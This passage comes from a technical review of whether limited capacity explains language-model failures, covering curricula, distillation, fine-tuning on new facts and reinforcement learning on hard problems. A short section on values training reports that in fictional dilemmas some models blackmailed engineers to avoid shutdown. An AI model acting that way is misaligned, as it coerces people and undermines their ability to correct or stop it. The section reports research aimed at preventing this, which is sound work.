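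Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment shows that the number of exposures to a fact affects recall, but it doesn't test whether the model lacked capacity. To test that, researchers would have to keep the exposures to a rare fact constant, remove unrelated facts, and see whether recall improved. Gu and colleagues came close to this test when they used fewer invented biographies, and work on selecting training data goes further.

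Compressing a trained model doesn't change how often it saw each fact during training, so if the full model recalls a fact and its quantised version doesn't, too few exposures cannot be the reason. But a compressed model's losses don't show what a smaller network would have failed to learn, because rounding can destroy more than the reduced capacity requires when the network can't rearrange what it stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their networks to 4 bits per parameter, the networks lost most of their knowledge, although 4 bits is in principle enough room for the 2 bits each parameter had held.

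Families such as Pythia, whose models of different sizes all trained on the same text, allow a better comparison. If the large model recalls a fact and the small one doesn't, the text contained enough exposures for at least one network to learn it. The small model might still have learned it with more training, which researchers can check by testing copies saved during the run. If its recall of rare facts is still rising when training ends, more exposures would probably help. If its recall has levelled off while the larger model's is still rising, a shortage of capacity is more likely, although poorly chosen training settings could produce the same result. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that finished models cannot show why a behaviour arose, and that researchers should study how it develops in training.

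## Curricula and teachers that are too advanced for the learner

Researchers can keep a network the same and change how they present the training material, for example by putting easy examples first or by having a stronger model write the answers. If the network then learns more, it had capacity that the other training left unused. If it doesn't, it may still have unused capacity, because another method might have worked. Studies of curricula and teachers therefore mostly measure the learner's present ability. They test capacity only if they also vary the learner's size and keep everything else the same.

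### Easy examples first

A curriculum is a deliberate order or selection of training material, usually by difficulty. Jeffrey Elman argued for "starting small" in a 1993 paper on how networks learn. In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the version that many later studies follow, which starts with the easiest examples and adds harder ones on a schedule.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether the order of training examples matters. They tried 180 schedules for adding examples on two standard collections of small photographs, and ran each schedule with the easy examples first, with the hard ones first and in random order. When training lasted as long as 100 ordinary passes through the data, no order gave a significant benefit.

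Many of the schedules beat the average of 540 ordinary runs. But the best of 180 schedules does well partly by luck, so the researchers also divided the ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and took the best group. No schedule significantly outperformed that group. One possible reason is that networks already learn easy examples first. Wu and colleagues found that similar networks learn the same images in much the same order, even when the images are shown in random order.

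Easy-first training did help when training was cut to one or five passes through the data, and when 20% to 80% of the images had wrong labels. But part of the benefit had little to do with order. In the one-pass runs, even a random order helped if the training set started small and grew. With 20% or 60% wrong labels, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. These tests of order used a single network design, so they don't show whether smaller networks gain more from easy-first training.

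### Curricula for language models

Language models usually see each text only once, and web text is noisy, so their training is closer to the conditions that favour an easy-first order. Even so, the benefit tends to fade. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of six measures of difficulty. Five of the six sorted orders gave better results than shuffling for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but by the end their lead had shrunk to little or nothing.

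The effect of a curriculum depends on how difficulty is measured. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) sorted texts by their estimated effect on the model's output instead of by features that people find difficult. Some of their models beat randomly ordered training by more than 10 percentage points on benchmarks. Sorting by human judgements of difficulty can also work. In *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025), adding articles in simple language did not improve overall results by itself, but putting them before articles in everyday language improved them, and the reverse order was harmful.

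These gains come from training on small amounts of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reviews a competition to train models on small datasets, mentions one curriculum that led to significant improvements, but the most consistent gains came from changes to the architecture, training objective, text preparation and training settings.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether small models gain more from a curriculum than large ones. Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens in different orders, and compared two of those orders at 1 billion parameters. They sorted the text by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency or by the variety of its verbs.

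With shuffled text, models with up to 160 million parameters got worse late in training, as Godey and colleagues had also found. Sorted text prevented the abrupt change in the final layer that accompanied this decline. At 410 million parameters, the order made little difference. The decline did not appear in runs of 60 billion tokens or fewer.

Steadier training did not generally produce better answers. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of "wh-" question by about 9 percentage points on average, but it gave no benefit at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least three" by about 14 points.

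The cause of the steadier training is also uncertain. Sorting by frequency moved computer code towards the start and general web pages towards the end, so it changed the order of sources as well as the order of difficulty. The curricula may also have compensated for a weakness in Pythia's layer design, since Kulkarni and colleagues' model, which lacks that design, did not get worse late in training.

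Other comparisons of model sizes disagree. *Beyond Repetition* (2025) reports that putting simplified text first, instead of mixing it in, raised scores by 0.1 to 0.4 points at 124 million parameters and gave no advantage at 256 million. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a different easy start, training models for 500 steps on artificial strings of matching brackets before ordinary text. This raised average scores by 1.0 points at 500 million and 1 billion parameters and by 1.1 points at 3 billion, compared with 500 extra steps on ordinary text, so the smallest models gained no more than the largest. Such warm-ups can also do harm, and *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) lists declines of about 11% for some combinations of model and language.

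The best position for a text also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) shows that the best position can be well before the end of training if the learning rate drops in large steps. Developers often save their best text for the end, when the learning rate is close to zero. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more curated text to the last 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant and then fell quickly, but slightly lowered the score when the rate fell gradually throughout. A curriculum can therefore fail because it is poorly matched to the learning rate, even if the network has ample capacity for the material.

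### Early material that gets in the way

The order of training material could matter more for small networks if early material occupies parts of the network needed for later material. Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested this on image networks of different widths in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. Each network first trained for 30,000 steps on either the real task or random labels for the same kind of images. It then trained for another 120,000 steps, three quarters of them on the real task.

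Small networks trained first on random labels ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that began with the real task, even though they had forgotten most of the random labels by then. The gap shrank as width increased and almost disappeared in the widest networks. Larger networks also tended to use sets of neurons that overlapped less for the random labels and the real task. Since small networks learned the task well when they started with it, they had enough capacity for it but could not make full use of that capacity after starting with random labels.

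The same researchers then trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, some models trained on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all the models trained on three parts English to one part of the other material. At every size, models that began with the other material had a higher loss on English than those that began with English.

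This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the models that began with English spent 87.5% of their steps on it and the others spent 37.5%. Some gap would be likely in any order. The researchers also gave larger models more training data, so a difference between sizes wouldn't show the effect of capacity alone.

Harwani and Zheng propose replacing 30% of training steps with a sample of the later material. This lowered the loss on English and on both kinds of text combined. But it also raised the share of English steps from 37.5% to about 56%, closer to the even split in their test. This better balance could explain part of the improvement.

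### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) asked in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* whether students always learn more from better teachers. They fine-tuned ten released models on worked solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 mathematics problems.

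The researchers compared long solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which tries alternatives and goes back over its steps, with short solutions by an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. In each comparison, they kept only the problems that both teachers had solved. The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

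| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
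| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger students did better with long ones. The small teacher was better only for students with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest differences mean little because one of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer on it raises the average by about 0.7 points.

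The gap seems to depend on what the student has already learned, as well as on its size. Training on long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than it hurt the general model of the same size. The mathematics model also gained more from the large teacher.

A rough estimate also makes a shortage of storage less likely. Even if each of the 5,383 long solutions had filled the limit of 16,384 tokens, together they would contain about 88 million tokens, or 265 million bits at 3 bits per token. The smallest student could hold about 1 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, although its earlier training had already used an unknown part of that.

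Small student models may copy the style of a long solution without its substance. After fine-tuning, the tokens whose ranking had changed most were mainly expressions such as "wait" and "But". In one example, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on long solutions repeated its reasoning endlessly. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning taught models mainly the style of the training examples.

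Li and colleagues propose mixing one long solution with every four short ones. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 with this mixture, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. Mixing one large-teacher solution with every four small-teacher ones gave 45.8, about six points more than either teacher alone.

### What happened when others repeated the test

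Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found that the mixed-data remedy had been tested with ten times as many examples per update, and therefore only a tenth as many updates. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the large teacher's solutions alone, with the same number of examples per update as the mixture, it did as well as one trained on the mixture or better. They did not repeat this check on the 3-billion-parameter student.

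They also tested the students before distillation, which the original study had not done. Distillation had lowered the mathematics scores in most cases. A teacher that looked better may therefore only have done less damage to the student's existing skills. Training with fewer updates did less damage, which could explain why the mixture seemed to help.

Kajitsuka and colleagues tested whether the gap matters when students have something to learn, using 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 percentage points. The students had 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and each teacher supplied all its correct solutions. When the researchers compared large and small teachers, distillation helped consistently on 11 tasks, and the smallest students learned better from the small teacher on eight of these. When they compared long and short solutions, distillation helped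 consistently on ten tasks, but the smallest students did better with short solutions on only two.

The choice of teacher made little difference on average. Across all tasks and students, students averaged 68.0% with the large teacher and 67.5% with the small one, and 69.1% with long solutions and 68.1% with short ones. Where the stronger teacher was clearly better, it was largely because it supplied more correct solutions. On a task about closing brackets, the large teacher solved 90 training problems and the small one 49, and the large teacher's students scored 18.5 points higher on average. When the researchers used only the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the difference fell to 3.25 points. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the counts of tasks are rough.

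### Answers close to the student's own

Another way to match material to a student is to choose answers to which the student assigns a high probability. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, had two teachers answer each of about 12,000 mathematics problems. They then trained one copy of each student on the answer in each pair that the student had given the higher probability, and another copy on the other answer.

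After one pass, the likely answers gave better results on nearly every test, whatever the student's size. After five passes, they were still better on almost all of the ten tests for students with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, but the unlikely answers were better on six tests for a 7-billion-parameter student and on nine for an 8-billion-parameter one. The unlikely answers harmed small students more than they helped large ones. On one test, they lowered the smallest student's score from 57.6 to 44.4 and raised the largest student's from 92 to 93.

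The students also differed in their earlier training, and the one with 7 billion parameters had specialised in mathematics. The fairest comparison is between the students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which belong to the same family. The smaller one did better when trained on likely answers on six tests and when trained on unlikely answers on three, so the difference may depend partly on size. But after one pass through the training data, the 8-billion student also did better with likely answers. Its capacity did not change between the first pass and the fifth, so its early difficulty with unlikely answers came from what it was able to do at that stage of training. The smaller students might also have needed more passes.

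Ordinary distillation trains a student model to continue the teacher's text, but in use the student has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) lists further remedies, including curricula that gradually increase the length or difficulty of the solutions.

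### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Publicly released student models have different and mostly unpublished training histories. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training all their models from scratch on English web text. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The student models learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than a written answer. Students improved as the teacher improved, but only up to a point, after which better teachers produced worse students.

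They fitted the student's loss, L_S, to the formula

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d × L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens in its training. L₀ is the loss that the same student would reach if it trained on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. The other symbols are positive constants. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

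A better teacher has a lower L_T, which reduces the first term of L_S. But it also increases G, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. Suppose three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and the student's loss is higher than theirs by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. The student's losses are then 2.7, 2.6 and 2.7, so the middle teacher is best.

The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be just as unsuitable as a large one trained briefly. An earlier study, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size, and found a fixed ratio between the two. Busbridge and colleagues treat this fixed ratio as a special case that holds when teachers get the best amount of training for their size.

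This experiment does vary capacity, since the students differ in size but train on the same kind of data. Larger students could make use of better teachers, but so could students trained on more tokens, because more training also lowers L₀. The researchers therefore describe the gap as a difference in both the functions a student can represent and its ability to find them, and their formula does not separate the two.

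They also found that, with enough text, a student trained without a teacher always did at least as well as a student of the same size trained with one. Capacity is therefore not the only limit, since a network that does badly under a very strong teacher can do better with the same number of parameters if it is trained differently. Distillation saves effort mainly when a teacher already exists and the student's training is fairly short.

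### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning data often includes questions about facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Many researchers suspected that this encourages hallucination, because it trains the model to give answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained new facts. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly with the number of them it learned.

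Stopping training before the model has learned most of the unknown examples should avoid much of the harm, but then the model doesn't learn the new facts either. Another option is to fine-tune on familiar examples. *Gradual Learning* describes a study in which fine-tuning on questions that a model could probably already answer gave higher test accuracy than fine-tuning on all the data, and better preserved the model's earlier knowledge.

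*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings that may explain the hallucinations. The first is that when fine-tuned models are asked a question they can't answer, they imitate the responses they were trained to give to unfamiliar questions. If those responses were confident names and dates, the model gives a confident name or date. The second is that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned that someone was born in Leeds might start to name Leeds as the birthplace of other people. Recent training would cause this distortion, which could happen even in a network with plenty of free storage.

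Gekhman and colleagues' experiment varied the share of unknown facts, so it tests how a model responds to training on such facts, not how much it can store. Wang and colleagues' experiment with adapters of different sizes comes closer to testing capacity. But it measured only recall of the new facts, so it doesn't show whether a larger adapter would also have preserved the model's older knowledge.

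### Training in values

Training in values can also fail to carry over to new cases. Anthropic researchers had earlier put models from several developers into fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model.

Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

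The result of direct training resembles brittle memorisation, since the models' good behaviour depended on similarity to the training cases. But these comparisons varied the training material, not the number of parameters, so they test present ability and give no evidence that the models lacked capacity. To test capacity, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same examples and documents, keep the training otherwise identical, and audit the models on unfamiliar cases. If small models followed the examples as well as large ones but learned less from the reasons, even with longer training, limited capacity would become a plausible explanation.

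## Reinforcement learning on problems the model cannot yet solve

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model learn from its own attempts instead of a teacher's solutions. The model tries a problem several times, an automatic check compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and it may learn a wrong method from one it solves by luck.

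### How a model learns from eight attempts

Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares attempts at the same problem with one another. A correct attempt has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0. Each attempt then gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

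Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.875/0.33 ≈ 2.65.

| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
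| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the model. A single success has a large effect. Because the check covers only the final answer, a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 8% in eight attempts and 47% in 64 attempts, but 64 attempts take eight times as much compute.

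*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many problems in a large collection give any training signal. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters, made eight attempts at each of about 78,000 maths problems. Its attempts included both successes and failures on only 12.2% of them. It failed every attempt on 6.3% and solved the other 81.5% every time, so most of the problems that gave no signal were too easy.

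Some of the failed answers had also been cut off by the length limit. When the researchers raised that limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens without changing the model's parameters, the share of problems the model never solved on a harder part of the collection fell from 33.1% to 10.6%.

### Training on one hard problem at a time

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines a problem as hard if the model fails all eight attempts before training. The table gives average scores on five maths tests after training on different parts of MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

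| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |
| Solved at least once | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

Training only on hard problems made two of the three models slightly worse. Training without the hard problems scored less than one point higher than training on all the problems, a difference of roughly one question on the smallest test.

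The researchers then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on copies of a single problem, and repeated this for ten problems at each difficulty level. In three of the ten hard runs, the model never received a reward and barely changed. In the other seven, it learned to solve its training problem almost every time, with very different effects on other problems.

| Success on the training problem at the start | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC | Minerva |
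|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0 | 31.3 | 41.0 | 16.2 |
| 43% | 71.4 | 37.2 | 48.2 | 25.7 |
| 0% | 70.2 | 32.3 | 44.6 | 27.2 |
| 0% | 67.6 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 23.2 |
| 2% | 66.2 | 31.6 | 43.4 | 21.7 |
| 0% | 61.8 | 29.8 | 28.9 | 23.5 |
| 0% | 59.2 | 29.2 | 33.7 | 25.4 |
| 2% | 48.0 | 25.7 | 31.3 | 21.7 |

Three of the seven runs on hard problems ended below the base model on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AMC, though all three improved on Minerva. None of the twenty runs on easier problems fell below the base model on MATH-500. The best of the seven hard-problem runs used a problem that the model already solved 43% of the time when training began. At that rate, eight failures in a row happen only about 1% of the time, so the problem was probably labelled hard by chance.

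### Rewards for the wrong reasons

One harmful problem asked for an angle in a diagram. The model sometimes wrote the correct answer, 40, with no working, and the check rewarded this answer. Over 58 training steps on this problem, average answer length fell from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. The answers became shorter before accuracy fell, which suggests that the model had learned to skip its working and then did worse on problems that needed it.

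Other problems were hard because the answer key was wrong. One question asked for the total cost of taking nine pills a day for 14 days. The model correctly calculated $574, but the key gave $41, the cost for one day. A model can earn a reward on this problem only by giving a wrong answer, so failing it isn't evidence of limited capacity.

The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not count how many hard problems had such faults. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) provide broader evidence by having GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning behind correct answers to 100 problems in each of three groups. The reasoning was worst on problems the model solved occasionally but improved little on during training. In one case, a model found the correct volume of a solid, 32, by treating the solid as a flat square, miscalculating the square's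 area as 256 and dividing by 8.

The same thing can happen outside mathematics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that a program can pass a formal check because its specification is too weak. All these cases resemble brittle memorisation, since the model learns a response that earns the reward on one problem but does not work on others.

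### Gains on unsolved problems, losses on easy ones

Hard problems look more useful in Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all of MATH and discarded the problems it still never solved. They divided the rest by difficulty and trained fresh copies of the original model on different parts. The table gives the percentage of test problems each copy solved at least once in 128 attempts.

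| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |

The gains from hard problems are at most about one point and come from single runs. In a repeat with a Llama model, training on hard problems did better than training on everything, but the resulting model scored below the base model on two of the three tests.

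The result for longer training is more informative. As training on hard problems increased from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved a growing share of the test problems that the base model had never solved. Meanwhile, its average accuracy on MATH-500 fell because it was forgetting how to solve easier problems. We would expect a model to solve some "never solved" problems just by trying again. When Lu and colleagues gave the untrained gpt-oss-120b eight more attempts at problems it had failed eight times, it solved 9.5% of them. But the share solved by luck would not rise steadily with training.

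Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems to primacy bias, a tendency to keep relying on what the network learned first. To test this, they pretrained a small handwritten-digit classifier on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then used RLVR to teach it the rare ones. The more unequal the pretraining data, the longer the network took to reach perfect accuracy on the rare digits in the training set. Since it did reach perfect accuracy, the delay came from its earlier training and not from a lack of capacity, much as in Harwani and Zheng's experiments with random labels.

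The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both found that training on hard problems can damage existing skills. The one-problem experiments measured accuracy on a single attempt, whereas Nguyen and colleagues mainly counted problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. A model can learn to solve more problems while solving each one less reliably. Nguyen and colleagues also discarded problems that their trained model never solved, which probably removed many with faulty answer keys.

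### Whether "hard" is a reliable label

Chen and colleagues called a problem unlearnable if the model solved it occasionally during training but still succeeded less than 10% of the time at the end. In three models with 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, 17% to 30% of the problems that started below 10% met this definition. Making sure every group of attempts included a correct one did not help, nor did using 64 attempts per problem or training directly on correct solutions.

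Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, re-examined this result with the smallest of the three models and 1,023 problems. The model did improve on the "unlearnable" problems, at about a third of the rate it improved on the learnable ones.

They also found that the labels were unreliable. Across pairs of evaluations of the same model, 63% of the problems labelled hard in either evaluation were labelled hard in both when the model had eight attempts per problem, and 73% when it had 16. They estimate that reaching 90% would take about 242 attempts per problem. The number of unlearnable problems ranged from 74 to 228, depending on how they combined the results of five training runs. Of 218 problems excluded because the model earned no reward on them in at least one run, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test with 128 attempts.

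Chen and colleagues proposed that the model represents unlearnable problems badly. Their evidence was that the parameter changes needed for these problems had little in common with those needed for others. Chakma and colleagues point out that hard problems provide fewer correct attempts for estimating these changes. In their data, the changes were 2.3 times as similar among easy problems as among unlearnable ones. The ratio fell to 1.5 when they used equal numbers of correct attempts, so the difference is real but smaller than it first appeared.

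Unreliable labels may matter more for explaining failures than for choosing training data. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of removing hard problems. One discarded over five times as much useful signal as the other, but the resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to show that the choice makes no difference.

### Partial solutions as hints

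Developers can discard the problems a model always fails, but then the model cannot learn from them. They can instead make those problems temporarily easier. Suppose a solution requires ten correct steps in a row, and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It will solve the problem once in ten billion attempts. If the prompt includes the first nine steps, it will succeed once in ten. After it has learned the last step, it can practise with only eight steps given, then seven, and so on until it needs none.

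Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, tested this on 1,000 problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed 512 times each. They kept sampling until the same model produced a correct solution to every problem, then cut each solution off at points between 40% and 80% of its length. They trained the model with these partial solutions as hints alongside the original problems. When tested without hints on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model improved its accuracy from 38.2% to 61.3%. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher than with the best alternative method given the same amount of computation.

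The model did more than copy the hints. For one problem, the hints often mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model used it in about 90% of its early attempts. During training it gradually switched to another theorem that it had used less than 2% of the time, and it made the same switch when it had no hint.

A hint can also describe a method without giving any of the solution. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the problem of finding every number base above 9 in which "17" divides "97". A hint might be to write both numbers in terms of the base, b. They become b + 7 and 9b + 7, and since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49.

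The main difficulty is that a model may come to depend on its hints. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a method that adjusts hint length to keep the success rate near a target and removes the hints by the end of training. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes hints only when every attempt has failed, and the method favours hints whose benefit should carry over to the original problem. Developers also use hints in large models. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving the model partial reasoning on hard problems and gradually withdrawing it.

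### Easier subproblems

Lu and colleagues tested whether solving a simpler problem first would help. They chose 98 problems on which gpt-oss-120b had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. They added an easier subproblem and its worked solution to each prompt, after checking that neither revealed the original problem's solution. The model then solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. It received no further training, so it could already carry out the rest of the reasoning.

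Their MagicBeanStalk method turns such subproblems into training material. A stronger model breaks a hard problem into simpler ones and keeps those that help a weaker model solve the original problem. It then writes new versions of the simplest problems and combines them into larger ones that need the same kind of reasoning as that problem. The researchers keep only the new problems that the model they are training sometimes solves.

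Training gpt-oss-120b on all 78,000 problems in the collection raised its average on eight maths tests by 1.1 points. Training it only on the problems with mixed results raised the average by 5.8 points, and using MagicBeanStalk raised it by 8.6. These results are for a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, but the models were also tested with other limits.

| Training problems | Change at 16,000 tokens | Change at 32,000 tokens |
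|---|---|---|
| Filtered from the collection | +5.8 | −3.9 |
| Variations written directly by a stronger model | +5.1 | −0.3 |
| MagicBeanStalk | +8.3 | +1.5 |

Much of the improvement at 16,000 tokens therefore seems to come from learning to finish within the limit. Doubling the limit raised the untrained model's score by 14.6 points, more than any of the training did. But on 47 especially hard competition problems, MagicBeanStalk raised accuracy from 16.2% to 27.1% at 32,000 tokens, which is better evidence that the model had learned to solve new kinds of problem.

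Rewriting a problem backwards can also make it easier. For example, a question asking for the cost of three dozen eggs at $0.50 each becomes one that gives the total of $18 and asks how many dozen were bought. In the study of sample difficulty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9 after training on hard problems rewritten this way, five to six points higher than after training on the originals.

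Subproblems do not always help. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on subproblems of problems it could not learn to solve. It learned the subproblems well but improved little on the original problems. The model may have lacked capacity, or the method may have been less effective because the model had to combine the skills by itself, whereas Lu and colleagues put the worked subproblem in the prompt. Measuring how the benefit of subproblems changes with model size would help to decide between these explanations, but neither team did this.

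### What would show a capacity limit

If a model can solve a problem by itself after training with hints, the problem was already within its capacity. Setlur and colleagues' model had produced a correct solution to every problem before training began. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the hint was still in the prompt, but it supplied little information relative to the model's capacity. A worked subproblem of 500 tokens contains at most about 9,000 bits, and a model with 120 billion parameters could store about 240 billion bits. Most of the evidence in this section therefore concerns what models can currently do rather than their capacity.

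A single problem can rarely reveal a capacity limit, since almost any language model could memorise one answer. The test has to use a family of problems, with examples the model has not seen. Setlur and colleagues prove that the best possible result of training with hints is also the best result on the original problems, but their proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces all the correct solutions. That assumption fails under a capacity limit, because no setting would solve the whole family.

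As with rare facts, the clearest test would compare models of several sizes that trained on the same text. If small models levelled off well below large ones on the same family of problems, even with hints and correct solutions, limited capacity would be the most likely explanation. The existing comparisons don't do this. For example, the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models each trained on problems that were hard for that model. Earlier training also has to be the same, because Chen and colleagues found that training a model on a further 20 billion tokens, without changing its size, made the parameter changes needed for hard problems more similar to those needed for other problems.

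To identify a limit on sequential computation, researchers would also have to vary the model's depth and the length of its answers separately, because written steps can make up for missing layers.

Nguyen and colleagues' model forgot easy problems while it trained only on hard ones, which can happen even in a network with plenty of room. Testing whether the problems compete for storage would require training a small model and a larger one on both kinds. If the small model kept forgetting easy problems while the larger one learned both kinds, a shortage of storage would be a much more plausible cause.

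## Tests of remedies for overloaded storage

Hints, curricula and better-matched teachers help a network use its existing capacity, but they can't make a network that can hold only half a million arbitrary facts store a million. A developer with that problem can train on fewer facts, add storage to the network, let the model look facts up, or teach it to refuse questions it can't answer.

### Why training on fewer facts can improve recall

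*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) measured how accurately networks recalled facts and compared this with the best accuracy their capacity would allow. Whenever the facts contained more information than the network could hold, accuracy fell below this limit. The shortfall was larger when some facts were much more common than others, as they are in ordinary text.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a rank-4 adapter recalled about 1,780 facts after training on 2,048, but only about 510 after training on 28,672. A developer who trained on only 2,048 facts picked at random from the larger set could therefore expect the model to recall more than three times as many facts, after a fourteenth as much training.

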